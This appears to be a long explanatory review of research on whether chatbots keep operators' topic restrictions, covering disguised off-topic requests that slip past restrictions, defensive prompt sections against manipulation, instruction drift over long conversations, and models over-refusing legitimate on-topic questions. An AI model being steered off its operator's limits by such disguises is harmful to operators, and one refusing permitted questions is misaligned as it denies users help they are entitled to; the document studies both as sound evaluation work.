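Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all three measures. GPT-5 did about as well on plain questions but answered more than a third of the disguised ones. Most open models did much worse when the question was disguised, including Qwen-3 235B, which had refused almost every plain question.

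The score alone would be a poor guide for an operator. Qwen-3 235B and GPT-4o mini have nearly the same score, but GPT-4o mini would refuse a third of the proper questions from a bank's customers, while Qwen-3 would refuse very few of them but answer most disguised off-topic questions. The score also gives plain and disguised questions equal weight. Few customers disguise their questions, so a bank worried about the occasional stray request should look mainly at the plain column. The disguised column matters more to a bank that expects people to use its chatbot as a free general assistant. Those people would get somewhat less accurate answers. Llama-3.3 70B answered 83.5% of the original exam questions correctly but only 71.3% of the versions disguised for the bank helper, and the accuracy of four other models fell by similar amounts.

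Claude 3.5 Haiku was unusual in refusing most disguised questions while answering 92% of the plain ones. It may have treated short exam questions as harmless and long, contrived requests as manipulation.

Reasoning before replying also changed refusal rates a lot, but not always in the same direction. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Five are single models with a switch for thinking. Turning it on lowered the refusal rate for plain questions in all five, and in the 32-billion-weight model the rate fell from 96.5% to 37.9%. For the other two sizes, the developer had trained a separate thinking version, which refused more than its non-thinking counterpart. The 30-billion-weight thinking version refused 99.5% of plain questions and 93.1% of disguised ones, and its score of 88.6 is the best of any open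 model in the study. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes a model more likely to justify answering, which could be true of the five models with a switch but doesn't fit the other two.

The weakness also appears in Chinese and Hindi. Llama-3.3 70B refused 4% of disguised questions in English, 8% in Chinese and 20% in Hindi, while Qwen-3 235B refused 29% in English and 62% in Hindi. These increases may be due more to the test than to the models, because the researchers translated the English disguises instead of writing new ones, and a disguise may be less convincing in translation. Some models also accepted fewer on-topic questions in other languages. Mistral 24B accepted 73% in English but only 49% in Hindi, so a bank with customers in several languages would have to test each language.

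Even a score of 97 doesn't mean a restriction is secure. Lei and colleagues found another rewording that got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a programming question the operator's prompt had prohibited. They withheld the details of the rewording.

### Which part of the prompt does the work

The 21 system prompts follow a common template with eight parts. Lei and colleagues added the parts one at a time on five open models (Llama-3.3 70B, Gemma-3 27B, Mistral 24B, Phi-4 15B and Qwen-3 30B), so the first version of each prompt had only its opening and the last had everything. This is the nearest thing in the study to a test of how an operator should write its list. Averaging the five models' English results gives these percentages:

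| Last part added to the prompt | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | On-topic accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | 53.2 | 2.3 | 88.4 |
| Primary role | 59.2 | 5.3 | 87.6 |
| Allowed behaviour | 59.7 | 6.4 | 87.2 |
| Forbidden behaviour | 65.2 | 10.1 | 87.9 |
| Defence against manipulation | 82.9 | 27.2 | 86.0 |
| Stock refusal | 89.1 | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| Examples | 89.8 | 31.2 | 80.7 |
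| Summary | 86.3 | 30.4 | 80.6 |

The bank helper's prompt opens by describing an assistant that handles balance inquiries, card activation and general banking questions, and that isn't a financial adviser. Adding the list of allowed behaviour, such as activating a card and explaining fees, changed almost nothing. The list of forbidden behaviour, which rules out payments, financial advice and unrelated subjects such as politics, raised refusals by about five percentage points.

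Adding the part on manipulation produced the largest improvement. This part tells the bank helper to discard off-topic requests bundled into banking questions and to "stay strictly scoped" to its own subjects. Llama-3.3 70B refused 33% of plain questions before this part was added and 73% afterward. Adding the stock refusal brought a further gain.

So an operator seems to gain more from adding "and refuse everything else" than from the list of permitted subjects itself.

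The experiment doesn't settle whether an allowlist beats a denylist. The researchers always added the parts in the same order, and the allowed list mostly repeated what the opening and the role had already said, so adding it could have little effect. The forbidden list mentioned hardly any of the subjects in the exam questions. The part on manipulation contains several instructions, and any of them might have caused the improvement. A cleaner test would use the same model and questions to compare a prompt containing only an allowlist and a default refusal with one containing only a carefully written denylist.

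Stricter prompts also made the models accept fewer on-topic questions. Lei and colleagues call this effect marginal, which fits Llama-3.3 70B, whose acceptance rate fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, but not Mistral 24B, whose rate fell from 90.6% to 71.7%. A longer prompt did not always help either. Llama-3.3 70B refused 84.6% of plain off-topic questions when its prompt included the stock refusal, but only 70.7% after the researchers added the examples and the summary.

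### Questions close to the permitted subject

A bank's chatbot can easily recognise an exam question about virology as off-topic. Real customers are more likely to ask about related subjects, such as tax, pensions or travel money, and older research suggests that these off-topic questions are harder to detect.

In 2024, Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA tested models on their dataset of conversations with inserted distractors. They kept the banking conversations out of the training data, so the trained models had to apply what they learned to a new field. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, refused 74% of the distractors written by a language model. NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model refused 23% before training on the dataset and 99% afterwards.

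The researchers suspected that these distractors were too easy. They asked two experts in dialogue systems to write five new ones for each of 20 banking conversations, and every model they had tested did worse:

| Model | Machine-written distractors refused | Human-written distractors refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.6% | 38.3% |
| Mixtral | 47.3% | 5.0% |
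| NVIDIA 43B before training | 22.9% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA 43B trained on GPT-4's distractors | 99.2% | 74.7% |
| NVIDIA 43B trained on Mixtral's distractors | 99.8% | 94.9% |

The last model looks best, but about a fifth of its refusals on the human-written test were of messages it should have answered. For the version trained on GPT-4's distractors, the share was only 4%.

The human-written distractors were harder partly because they stayed closer to the conversation. When a customer wanted to close an account, the machine-written distractor was about trends in digital payments, while the human-written one was a question about how many pending transactions the customer had. Sreedhar and colleagues found that the human-written distractors were more similar in meaning to the messages before them. A flight-booking assistant would also find it much harder to recognise a question about Miami's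 beaches as off-topic, when the customer has just booked a trip there, than a request for a good novel.

The question about pending transactions falls outside the narrow task of closing an account, but it would be on-topic for a bank whose allowlist includes accounts. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the distractors by the kind of instruction they violated. Two thirds of the machine-written ones went outside the permitted subjects, compared with one third of the human-written ones. The rest broke other rules, such as those about the order of the conversation or the chatbot's tone. The drop from 74% to 52.5% therefore reflects both subtler changes of subject and a different set of rules. The scoring may also have been harsh, because it relied on finding phrases from a stock refusal. A chatbot that politely steered the customer back to the account in its own words could count as having failed.

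A newer test appears to show a much worse problem. In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organisations, gave each an allowlist and a denylist, and wrote 5,920 single questions to match the entries. The financial company, for example, permits questions about the published terms and rates of its products and forbids investment advice. The seven models tested correctly handled 97.5% to 99.8% of plain permitted questions, but only 13% to 40% of plain forbidden questions and 3% to 20% of disguised forbidden ones. GPT-5 scored lowest on both kinds of forbidden question, although it had refused 98% of the plain questions in OffTopicEval.

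One reason for the contrast is that investment advice is much closer to a financial company's business than virology is. Another is that Choi and colleagues count a reply to a forbidden question as correct only if the chatbot explicitly refuses and breaks no rule. For example, their carmaker forbids any mention of rival manufacturers. If a customer asks how the carmaker's car compares with a rival's, and the chatbot describes only the carmaker's, it has followed the denylist but fails the test because it didn't explicitly refuse. Some of the failures must be real breaches, but the percentages can't be read as breach rates.

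The results also don't show that models obey allowlists and ignore denylists, although Choi and colleagues describe them as an asymmetry between the two. The permitted questions test whether the chatbot is willing to help, and a chatbot with no restrictions would pass nearly all of them. Testing an allowlist requires a request that it doesn't mention, such as the lasagne recipe. The researchers didn't test this, because they wrote every question to match an entry on one of the lists.

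The study did include a useful check on excessive caution, using permitted questions that resemble forbidden ones. In one, a user tells a hospital's chatbot that a colleague has collapsed clutching his chest, and asks for the emergency cardiac unit's number and which entrance the ambulance should use. The chatbot may not diagnose, but it should answer because it is allowed to give directions and phone numbers. GPT-5 handled 97% of such questions correctly and Llama-3.3 70B 80%. A denylist entry such as "no diagnoses" can evidently make some models refuse questions that only sound medical.

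### Requests that are partly permitted

Many real requests are partly on-topic and partly off-topic. If a customer asks what interest a savings account pays and whether to put her inheritance in it, the chatbot should state the rate and decline to advise.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested this on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than any of the models above. They created 30 imaginary companies with 882 rules in total, and generated 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. For each request, they decided in advance what a good reply had to include and leave out, so a model could fail by saying too much or too little.

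Five of the models also received the requests split into simpler ones that each involved a single rule. They made errors on 2.4% to 4.2% of these, compared with 15.9% to 49.3% when the same rules applied together in one request. The added length of the combined requests doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the longest quarter had almost the same error rate as the shortest.

In about 40% of the combined requests, the chatbot had to answer a permitted part and omit a forbidden one. These requests come closest to testing a topic list, although the forbidden part could be a kind of advice or a piece of information instead of a topic. GPT-5.5 failed on 13% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 46%.

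The low error rates for single rules suggest that newer models can usually follow one clear rule in a fresh conversation. They also make it more likely that many of the failures in the *Compass* test came from its strict definition of refusal, although the two studies used different rules and mostly different models.

The error rates for combined requests are harder to apply to a real bank because Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose particular mistakes. In a smaller comparison on two models, requests produced by their method had a 32% error rate, compared with 4% for requests that a language model wrote from the company's rules. Everyday messages would probably be much easier than the 900 requests. However, the automatic judge was lenient and missed 30% of the errors that people found when they checked 200 replies.

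Mixed requests like these are common. In 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots that people labelled for the study, 47.6% involved more than one rule, and the chatbots made mistakes about three times as often on those as on the others. A bank that tested only clean examples, half about cards and half about recipes, would miss the harder exchanges, which made up nearly half of that traffic.

### From the first turn to the fiftieth

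In a single-question test, the operator's prompt makes up most of the model's context. By turn 50, the prompt is a small part of the context, which also includes the chatbot's earlier replies.

Earlier turns could make a chatbot more or less likely to refuse an off-topic question. A chatbot that has already refused three questions about pensions may be more likely to refuse a fourth, because it can imitate its earlier refusals. One that has answered a borderline question may keep answering. A refusal rate measured at turn 1 can't distinguish these cases, because the chatbot has no earlier replies to imitate.

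Single-question tests can, however, keep testers from wrongly blaming a breach on the length of a conversation. GPT-5 refused 98.4% of plain off-topic questions in OffTopicEval. If somebody asked it 50 such questions, each in a new conversation and with the same independent chance of a refusal, the probability of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.984⁵⁰, or about 55%. A tester who finds one breach in 50 turns of off-topic questions therefore hasn't shown that the rule weakened. To show that, the tester would have to ask the same questions at turn 1 and at turn 50, many times over, and compare the refusal rates.

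Sreedhar and colleagues made a small comparison of this sort in 2024. They took 20 on-topic conversations, inserted distractors at different points and recorded how often each model answered them:

| Model | Answered at turn 1 | Answered at turn 5 | Answered at turn 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14% | 16% | 19% |
| Mixtral | 26% | 43% | 52% |
| NVIDIA 43B before training | 22% | 71% | 86% |
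| NVIDIA 43B after training | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Elsewhere in the paper they count the user's message and the chatbot's reply as separate turns, so their ninth turn may be only the customer's fifth message. The models are old and the sample is small, but two of the models switched places between the first turn and the ninth. NVIDIA's untrained model was slightly better than Mixtral at staying on topic at the first turn and far worse by the ninth, so an operator who chose between them using a single-question test would have picked the wrong one.

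## What length alone does to a restriction

To test whether length alone weakens a rule, researchers fill the context with ordinary messages that don't try to trick the chatbot, test the rule at the end, and compare the result with a shorter conversation. NVIDIA's small comparison from 2024 suggested that a few on-topic exchanges can be enough to weaken some models' adherence to a topic restriction. Most later experiments test rules about format or wording, so they apply to topic allowlists only by analogy.

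### Banking questions before an off-topic one

Lei and colleagues tested topic restrictions directly on five open models, using the bank helper from OffTopicEval. They asked K banking questions that the models almost never refuse, then an off-topic question, and measured how often the models refused the off-topic question as K grew. They also reported a "flip rate", apparently the share of questions whose outcome changed when banking questions came first.

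In one panel of the two-panel results chart, Qwen-3 refused about 99% of the off-topic questions however many banking questions came first, and its flip rate was zero. Gemma and Mistral started with high refusal rates that fell slightly, and their flip rates were 3 to 6%. Llama and Phi-4 started with lower refusal rates, which also fell.

The paper's text describes the questions in this panel as disguised, but the chart's caption labels them plain. The caption is probably right. In the main results, Gemma-3 27B refused 94% of plain questions and only 18% of disguised ones, so its high starting refusal rate in this panel is unlikely to come from disguised questions.

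The other panel, presumably for disguised questions, is harder to interpret because the text and caption disagree about what it measures. The text describes an attack success rate that rises with K, which would mean that the banking questions weakened the restriction. The caption calls it the refusal rate, which would mean that they strengthened it. The text also describes Mistral's rate as very high throughout. This sounds more like a refusal rate, since Mistral refused 76% of disguised questions in the main test, but the chart doesn't give a reliable answer.

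For plain questions, a run of innocent banking questions slightly weakened the restriction in some models and had almost no effect in at least one. This is reassuring, but it comes from one assistant and from exam questions that have little to do with banking. A question closer to banking, such as one about pensions, might have got past the restriction more easily.

### A prohibition that faded while a requirement held

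Gamage (2026) ran a much larger experiment using formatting rules, with 4,416 trials on 12 models. The paper, *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, uses "omission constraints" to mean prohibitions and "commission constraints" to mean requirements.

In each trial, the model helped engineers investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the user told it to read a policy file and acknowledge the eight rules inside. Three rules required the model to start every reply with "STATUS:", end it with an audit tag, and include the incident number INC-08453. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings marked with #, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". The user asked for specific checks up to turn 5 and after that just told the model to continue. The user asked for a detailed incident report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20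 or 25, depending on the trial, and a program checked whether the report obeyed each rule.

Gamage ran three versions of the conversation. The plain version gave the model only the three tools it needed. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens of text unrelated to the rules. The third replaced those descriptions with neutral ones of similar length, to separate the effect of content from that of length, but it was run on only two models.

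Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline. These are the percentages of its reports that obeyed each rule in the plain version, with 30 trials at each depth:

| Turn | No bullet points | No code blocks | No headings | No first person | No "however" | Incident number included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 53 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 13 | 37 | 73 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
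| 16 | 33 | 77 | 93 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| 20 | 27 | 80 | 97 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| 25 | 20 | 53 | 87 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

An operator who checked only for the incident number, and not for the bullet points, would have thought the model was still following the policy.

But the paper's title overstates the results. Mistral's compliance fell sharply for two of the five prohibitions and hardly at all for the others. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but it followed the other four prohibitions at least 90% of the time at every depth. Not every requirement held, either. Qwen added the audit tag to fewer than half of its reports, even at turn 5.

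The models also differed greatly. Nemotron's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 77% to 43% by turn 10 but had risen to 63% by turn 25. Gemma 4 followed all eight rules in every plain trial, and with the extra tool descriptions it broke a rule in only 2 of 185 trials. Gamage couldn't explain why.

For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether the report broke at least one rule. In the plain version, the share of reports that did so rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku. For GPT-4.1 it went from 10% to 3%, with no clear trend in between. All of GPT-4o mini's reports broke a rule at every depth, so a longer conversation couldn't make its score worse.

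The bullet-point rule may have faded most because chatbots are strongly inclined to use bullet points when asked for a detailed report, whereas they can easily write one without the word "however". If so, a topic restriction may be more like the bullet-point rule, because developers train chatbots to answer questions, which inclines them to answer off-topic ones too.

### How many turns are safe?

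Gamage defines a model's *safe turn depth* as the turn at which its obedience to a rule falls to 50%, estimated by drawing a straight line between the two nearest depths tested. Let C(t) be the share of trials that obey the rule at turn t, t₁ the last tested depth above 50% and t₂ the first below it. Then

safe turn depth = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (C(t₁) − 0.5) / (C(t₁) − C(t₂)).

Mistral obeyed the bullet-point rule in 53.3% of trials at turn 10 and 36.7% at turn 13. By linear interpolation, its safe turn depth, the point where compliance falls to 50%, is about 10.6. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.0 to 16.7, because there were so few trials.

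"Safe" is a poor name for a depth at which the model breaks the rule half the time. A bank might want the model to follow the rule 95% of the time. By that standard, Mistral had no safe depth for the bullet-point rule, which it followed only 73% of the time at turn 5.

The published figure for Qwen, 7.1 turns, also conflicts with Gamage's definition of the measure. That definition uses the version with extra tool descriptions, in which Qwen's obedience was already down to 10% at turn 5 and so never crossed 50%. The 7.1 figure matches the plain version instead. Gamage advises operators to restate their rules before the safe turn depth, but does not report testing this.

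Tokens may be a better unit than turns for measuring conversation length. When Gamage fitted a statistical model to the results, the number of tokens in the context predicted failures, and the number of turns did not improve the prediction. At turn 5, the context averaged about 2,600 tokens in the plain version, and Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule was 73%. With the extra tool descriptions, the context averaged about 12,600 tokens and compliance was 50%. By turn 25, compliance was 20% in both versions.

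The content of the added text mattered too. The neutral descriptions were somewhat longer than the cloud-computing ones, but they raised failures only 38% as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash and not at all in Llama 3.3 70B. A bank should therefore count everything its software adds to the context, such as account records and tool descriptions. A short chat with many account lookups might make a model more likely to break a rule than a long chat with none.

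It is uncertain how far these results apply to a topic allowlist. Gamage used formatting rules instead of real prohibitions, such as never revealing a password, because a program can check formatting exactly. The model also read the rules in a file at turn 2. Models learn to give such files less authority than the system prompt, so the same rules might have lasted longer there.

### Changes of subject and newer models

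In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Myung (2026) tested a limit on answer length. The user began by asking for answers of at most five sentences, chatted about unrelated subjects, and then asked for something that invited a long answer, such as the whole history of the Byzantine Empire. For comparison, Myung also put the limit and a similar question in a single message.

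GPT-4o kept to five sentences 96% of the time with the single message and 63% after the conversation. GPT-4o mini fell from 93% to 24%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 96% to 89%.

Obedience didn't fall consistently as conversations got longer. Across all the models, it was 40% at five turns, 38% at seven, 15% at eight and 25% at eleven. Myung appears to count each message as a turn, which would make a five-turn conversation only five messages long. Myung concludes that distractions matter more than length. The range of lengths is too narrow to rule out that length has an effect, but most of the drop in obedience had clearly happened within a few messages.

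A topic allowlist might offer some protection here, because a bank's chatbot that stays on topic won't build up a history of unrelated chat. That protection would disappear once the chatbot started answering off-topic questions.

Newer models seem to do better. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on rules about numbers, format, logic, facts and roles. A reply passed only if it followed the rule and did what the user had just asked. The average pass rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so length made almost no difference over that range. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than the others, falling from 64% to 54%.

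They then tested the other six models in longer conversations, checking only whether the reply followed the rule. The models did so in 94.4% of cases at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. With 72 replies at each depth, the drop between turns 30 and 50 is about four extra failures. The decline was steeper in a separate trial that used the stricter pass mark and only three models. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 54% to 32.5%. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 1,400 conversations with 50 turns each, also reports that models follow users' instructions less accurately as conversations lengthen.

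Zhu and Yuan describe one failure that resembles a breach of a topic list. GPT-5.4 was told never to recommend a product costing more than $50, but eight turns later it recommended headphones costing $349.

### Diluted attention

One explanation for instruction drift is that the rule makes up less and less of what the model reads. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes an instruction as "buried" under thousands of tokens of the model's own replies.

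The explanation rests on how language models use their context. To choose each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from all of them in proportion. This is called *attention*, and the weights always add up to 1. Suppose that a rule has r tokens, that each of them attracts w times as much attention as an ordinary token, and that the context contains n ordinary tokens. The rule's share of the attention is then

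rw / (rw + n).

When the context has 1,000 other tokens, the share for a 60-token rule with w = 20 is 1,200 / 2,200, or about 55%. With 20,000 other tokens, it falls to 1,200 / 21,200, or about 6%.

A real model performs many such calculations in parallel, and it can learn in training to give instructions a much larger w. Dilution therefore doesn't have to make a model break its restriction, and differences in training might explain why Gemma 4 kept to its restriction when Mistral didn't. Gamage favours dilution as the main cause but couldn't observe the attention weights, because the companies that serve the models don't reveal them.

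Whenever a model broke a rule in their main test, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to list its instructions. It could state the rule it had just broken in 70 of 79 cases (88.6%), so the models usually hadn't simply forgotten the rule. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) mentions an earlier benchmark, DriftBench, in which models also restated rules accurately while breaking them. These results don't rule out dilution, because a question about the rules directs the model's attention to them. But they do mean an operator can't check whether a restriction is working by asking the chatbot what its restrictions are.

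### Imitation of earlier replies

Language models also tend to continue patterns in their context. If the chatbot has started its last ten replies with "STATUS:", the pattern alone makes it likely to start the next one the same way. Leaving out bullet points creates a much less obvious pattern, and a single reply that includes them gives the model something to copy. This could explain Gamage's results even if dilution played no part, and Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

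Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested imitation directly with the VerIFY benchmark. They put one of 28 rules in the user's first message, such as "Respond using bullet points" or a ban on the word "hate". They then filled the conversation with stock questions and answers, presenting the answers as the model's own earlier replies. They edited every reply to obey the rule in one version, edited every reply to break it in another, and left the replies unchanged in a third. The model wrote only the last reply, which a program checked against the rule.

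These are the percentages of final replies by Llama 3 70B that obeyed the rule:

| Earlier replies | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obeyed the rule | 83.2 | 82.1 | 77.5 |
| Left unedited | 62.5 | 52.9 | 49.3 |
| All broke the rule | 58.9 | 31.1 | 16.1 |

At 50 turns, obedience to the same rule ranged from 16% to 78% across the three versions. The other three models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 27B, also obeyed most often after obedient replies and least often after disobedient ones.

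Imitation could even take the place of a rule. When the researchers removed the rule but kept the obedient replies, Llama 3 70B still followed the missing style rules 58% of the time at 50 turns, compared with 3% after unedited replies. After 49 disobedient replies, repeating the rule in every user message raised overall obedience only from 16% to 31%. If dilution were the whole problem, a copy of the rule in the newest message should have helped far more.

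Some decline remained even when all the earlier replies were obedient, especially in Gemma 2 27B, which fell from 77% at 10 turns to 64% at 50. The conversations averaged under 5,000 tokens at 50 turns, so there was little text to dilute the restriction. Both processes probably contribute, in proportions that vary by model.

VerIFY doesn't settle Gamage's claim that prohibitions fade faster than requirements. Llama 3 70B's raw scores seem to contradict it. After unedited replies, the model's obedience to style rules fell from 45% at 10 turns to 28% at 50, while its obedience to the other rules, mostly bans on words or letters, fell only from 78% to 68%. But the model followed these other rules about 60% of the time when it had never seen them, since an answer about photosynthesis, for example, rarely contains the word "hate" anyway. Subtracting what the model did without a rule gives a fairer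 comparison. The benefit of stating a rule fell from 38 to 25 percentage points for style and from 13 to 5 for the others, so by this measure the bans lost a larger part of their effect. In Llama 3 8B, however, the style rules lost more.

A test of a topic allowlist can go wrong in the same way. A banking chatbot that receives only banking questions will stay within its allowlist even if the allowlist no longer affects its answers.

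*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect on tasks such as programming and arithmetic. When a simulated user revealed the requirements one at a time, the average score of 15 models fell from 90% to 65%, partly because the models relied too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers. The comparison with a topic restriction is loose, because these were new requirements rather than standing rules.

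If a chatbot imitates its earlier turns, answering permitted questions should make it less likely to refuse a forbidden one. Suppose a customer asks 49 proper questions about cards and accounts, and the chatbot correctly answers them all. It has obeyed its allowlist, but the context now contains 49 examples of answering and none of refusing. If the customer then asks about tax, that pattern makes an answer more likely. The small declines that Lei and colleagues found after a run of banking questions fit this prediction, but they would also fit dilution.

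In another experiment by Lei and colleagues, a chatbot for a human-resources department first answered one disguised off-topic question and then received others. The version built on Llama-3.3 70B had refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions in fresh conversations, but it refused only 53% after the first breach. The versions built on Gemma-3 27B and Mistral 24B still refused over 99%. Llama may have been copying its own mistake, or it may have been following the disguised question, which the researchers wrote to tell the chatbot not to refuse and which was still in the context.

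### Six ways to recover from a mistake

Robinette and colleagues also tried to restore obedience after a mistake. They began with a conversation in which every reply obeyed the rule, inserted one that broke it, let the model write the next four replies, and then tested it. They compared six remedies:

| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 46.4 | 61.7 | 80.0 |
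| Repeat the rule | 63.3 | 77.6 | 65.4 | 84.3 |
| Explain the mistake and repeat the rule | 63.1 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 86.3 |
| Replace the bad reply with a corrected one | 63.6 | 52.4 | 61.2 | 80.4 |
| Explain the mistake, show a corrected reply and repeat the rule | 53.7 | 73.5 | 61.8 | 84.8 |
| Replace the conversation with a summary and the rule | 61.0 | 79.4 | 60.0 | 78.8 |
| Reserve attention for the rule | 41.0 | 83.1 | not tested | not tested |

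The figures are percentages of final replies that obeyed the rule, averaged over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 79%" is the relative increase from 46.4% to 83.1% in Gemma 2 27B. Most of the other gains were only a few percentage points, and some remedies lowered compliance.

In Gemma 2 27B, replacing the bad reply removed the example that the model might imitate, but this helped much less than repeating the rule. Dilution, or something like it, therefore seems to contribute more to this model's drift than the imitation results alone would suggest.

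Reserving attention is the most direct test of dilution. The researchers changed the model's internal calculation so that it worked out its attention to the rule separately from its attention to everything else, and then combined the two results as

a = 0.6 × a_rule + 0.4 × a_rest.

With 60% of its attention reserved for the rule at any conversation length, Gemma 2 27B followed the rule 84% of the time at 10 turns and 81% at 50, compared with 74% and 32% without any remedy. The same change often made Gemma 7B decline to answer, and reserving a larger share made it write gibberish. A bank that rents its model couldn't make this change because it has no access to the model's internal calculations.

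The other five remedies change only the text, but they can't start until something has detected a bad reply. A few lines of code can detect when a reply breaks a rule about bullet points. For a topic allowlist, the bank would need a topic classifier, and it could then simply block the off-topic reply before the customer saw it.

VerIFY tested models from 2024, with the rules in a user message instead of a system prompt. The effects may differ quite a bit in size in a current model with the rules in a system prompt, and Zhu and Yuan's results on newer models suggest they would usually be smaller.

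### Would a required refusal last longer?

If requirements last longer than prohibitions, an operator might try writing its allowlist as a requirement. The bank could replace "Never discuss anything except accounts, cards and branches" with "If a question is about anything else, reply: 'I can only help with accounts, cards and branches.'" The chatbot would then have a specific reply to give.

None of these experiments compared the two wordings over a long conversation, so the idea is untested, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Gamage's policy file paired two of its prohibitions with a required alternative, telling the model to use numbered lists instead of bullet points and to write "this agent" instead of "I". Mistral almost always obeyed the first-person rule, but compliance with the bullet-point rule fell the most.

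All the system prompts in OffTopicEval already contain a stock refusal, and adding it raised refusal rates in single-question tests. But it doesn't fully protect a chatbot, since the banking questions weakened some of the models even with the refusal in the bank helper's prompt.

The analogy may also not hold, because the incident number appeared in every reply and so the model always had recent examples to copy. A refusal sentence appears only when somebody asks an off-topic question. If a conversation has stayed on cards for 49 turns, the chatbot has never used the sentence and has no earlier example of it to copy.

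An operator could get around this by requiring something in every reply. The bank might tell the chatbot to begin each reply with a label naming the permitted topic, such as "Topic: cards", or with "Topic: none" followed by the refusal, and the bank's software could remove the label before the customer saw it. The label would give the chatbot a pattern to imitate and make it classify each question before answering. But the chatbot might come to write the label out of habit, without classifying the question. At turn 13, Mistral included the incident number in all of its reports but used forbidden bullet points in 63% of them, so a chatbot might similarly write "Topic: cards" and then give a lasagne recipe.

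## Persona drift and its bearing on topic limits

An operator's prompt usually gives the chatbot a topic rule and a role, such as "You are a help assistant for the bank". The role restricts topics only by implication. For example, people don't expect a bank's help assistant to write wedding speeches.

A chatbot that stops acting as a bank's assistant might also stop refusing off-topic requests. Developers train models to be general assistants that help with almost anything harmless, so a model that reverts to that default would probably provide a lasagne recipe if asked. This is plausible, but the role and the topic limit are separate instructions, and a model could stop following one while still following the other.

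### Staying in character and staying within limits

People who build role-playing chatbots have a similar problem, since a chatbot playing a medieval queen shouldn't be able to explain vaccines. *Character-LLM* (2023) uses the term "character hallucination" for answers that draw on knowledge the character couldn't have. To prevent them, it trains models on "protective scenes", in which somebody keeps asking the character about such things and the character reacts with confusion. After training on a small number of these scenes, the models also pretended ignorance when asked new questions. So a role can limit what a model answers, at least if developers train the model to stay within that role's knowledge.

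But a model can stay in its role and still break the limit. *Staying In Character* (2026) presents a test built from eight novels, in which some questions go beyond what a character could know at that point in the story. A model that gives the true answer to such a question fails it, however well it imitates the character. *CHARM* (2026) distinguishes failures where the model doesn't recognise that a question is out of bounds from those where it does but answers anyway. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports that small formatting changes can determine whether a model keeps to a character's boundary.

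A bank's chatbot could fail in the same way by giving the lasagne recipe in the bank's cheerful house style. An operator who checked only whether the chatbot still sounded like the bank would not notice that it had broken its topic limits.

### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on long conversations in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each made up of one message from each copy and counted as two turns. Each copy had its own system prompt. For example, one might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the first copy's message with a test question and used a short program to score how well the second copy's answer followed its system prompt. They then discarded the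 answer so that the test didn't affect the conversation.

On average across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also gradually adopted the instruction the researchers had given its conversation partner. The benchmark's 100 prompts covered characters, languages, answer formats, multiple-choice replies and facts to remember, but none specified which topics were permitted.

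Li and colleagues also measured the share of a smaller model's attention that went to its system prompt. The share stayed almost level within each reply and dropped sharply between replies. The growing number of tokens alone does not explain this pattern, since it should make the share fall steadily as the model writes. The researchers suggest that the user's messages cause most of the decline, because they introduce material unlike the prompt, whereas the model's own words stay close to it. The measurements come from one part of one small model, and the researchers treat the link between attention and drift as a hypothesis.

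Their remedy, *split-softmax*, increases the prompt's share of attention. If the share is π, the software replaces it with

π′ = πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1,

and reduces the attention to everything else so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This kept the model closer to its prompt but lowered its scores on general-knowledge questions, and stronger settings lowered them more.

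### Roles that fade towards the default

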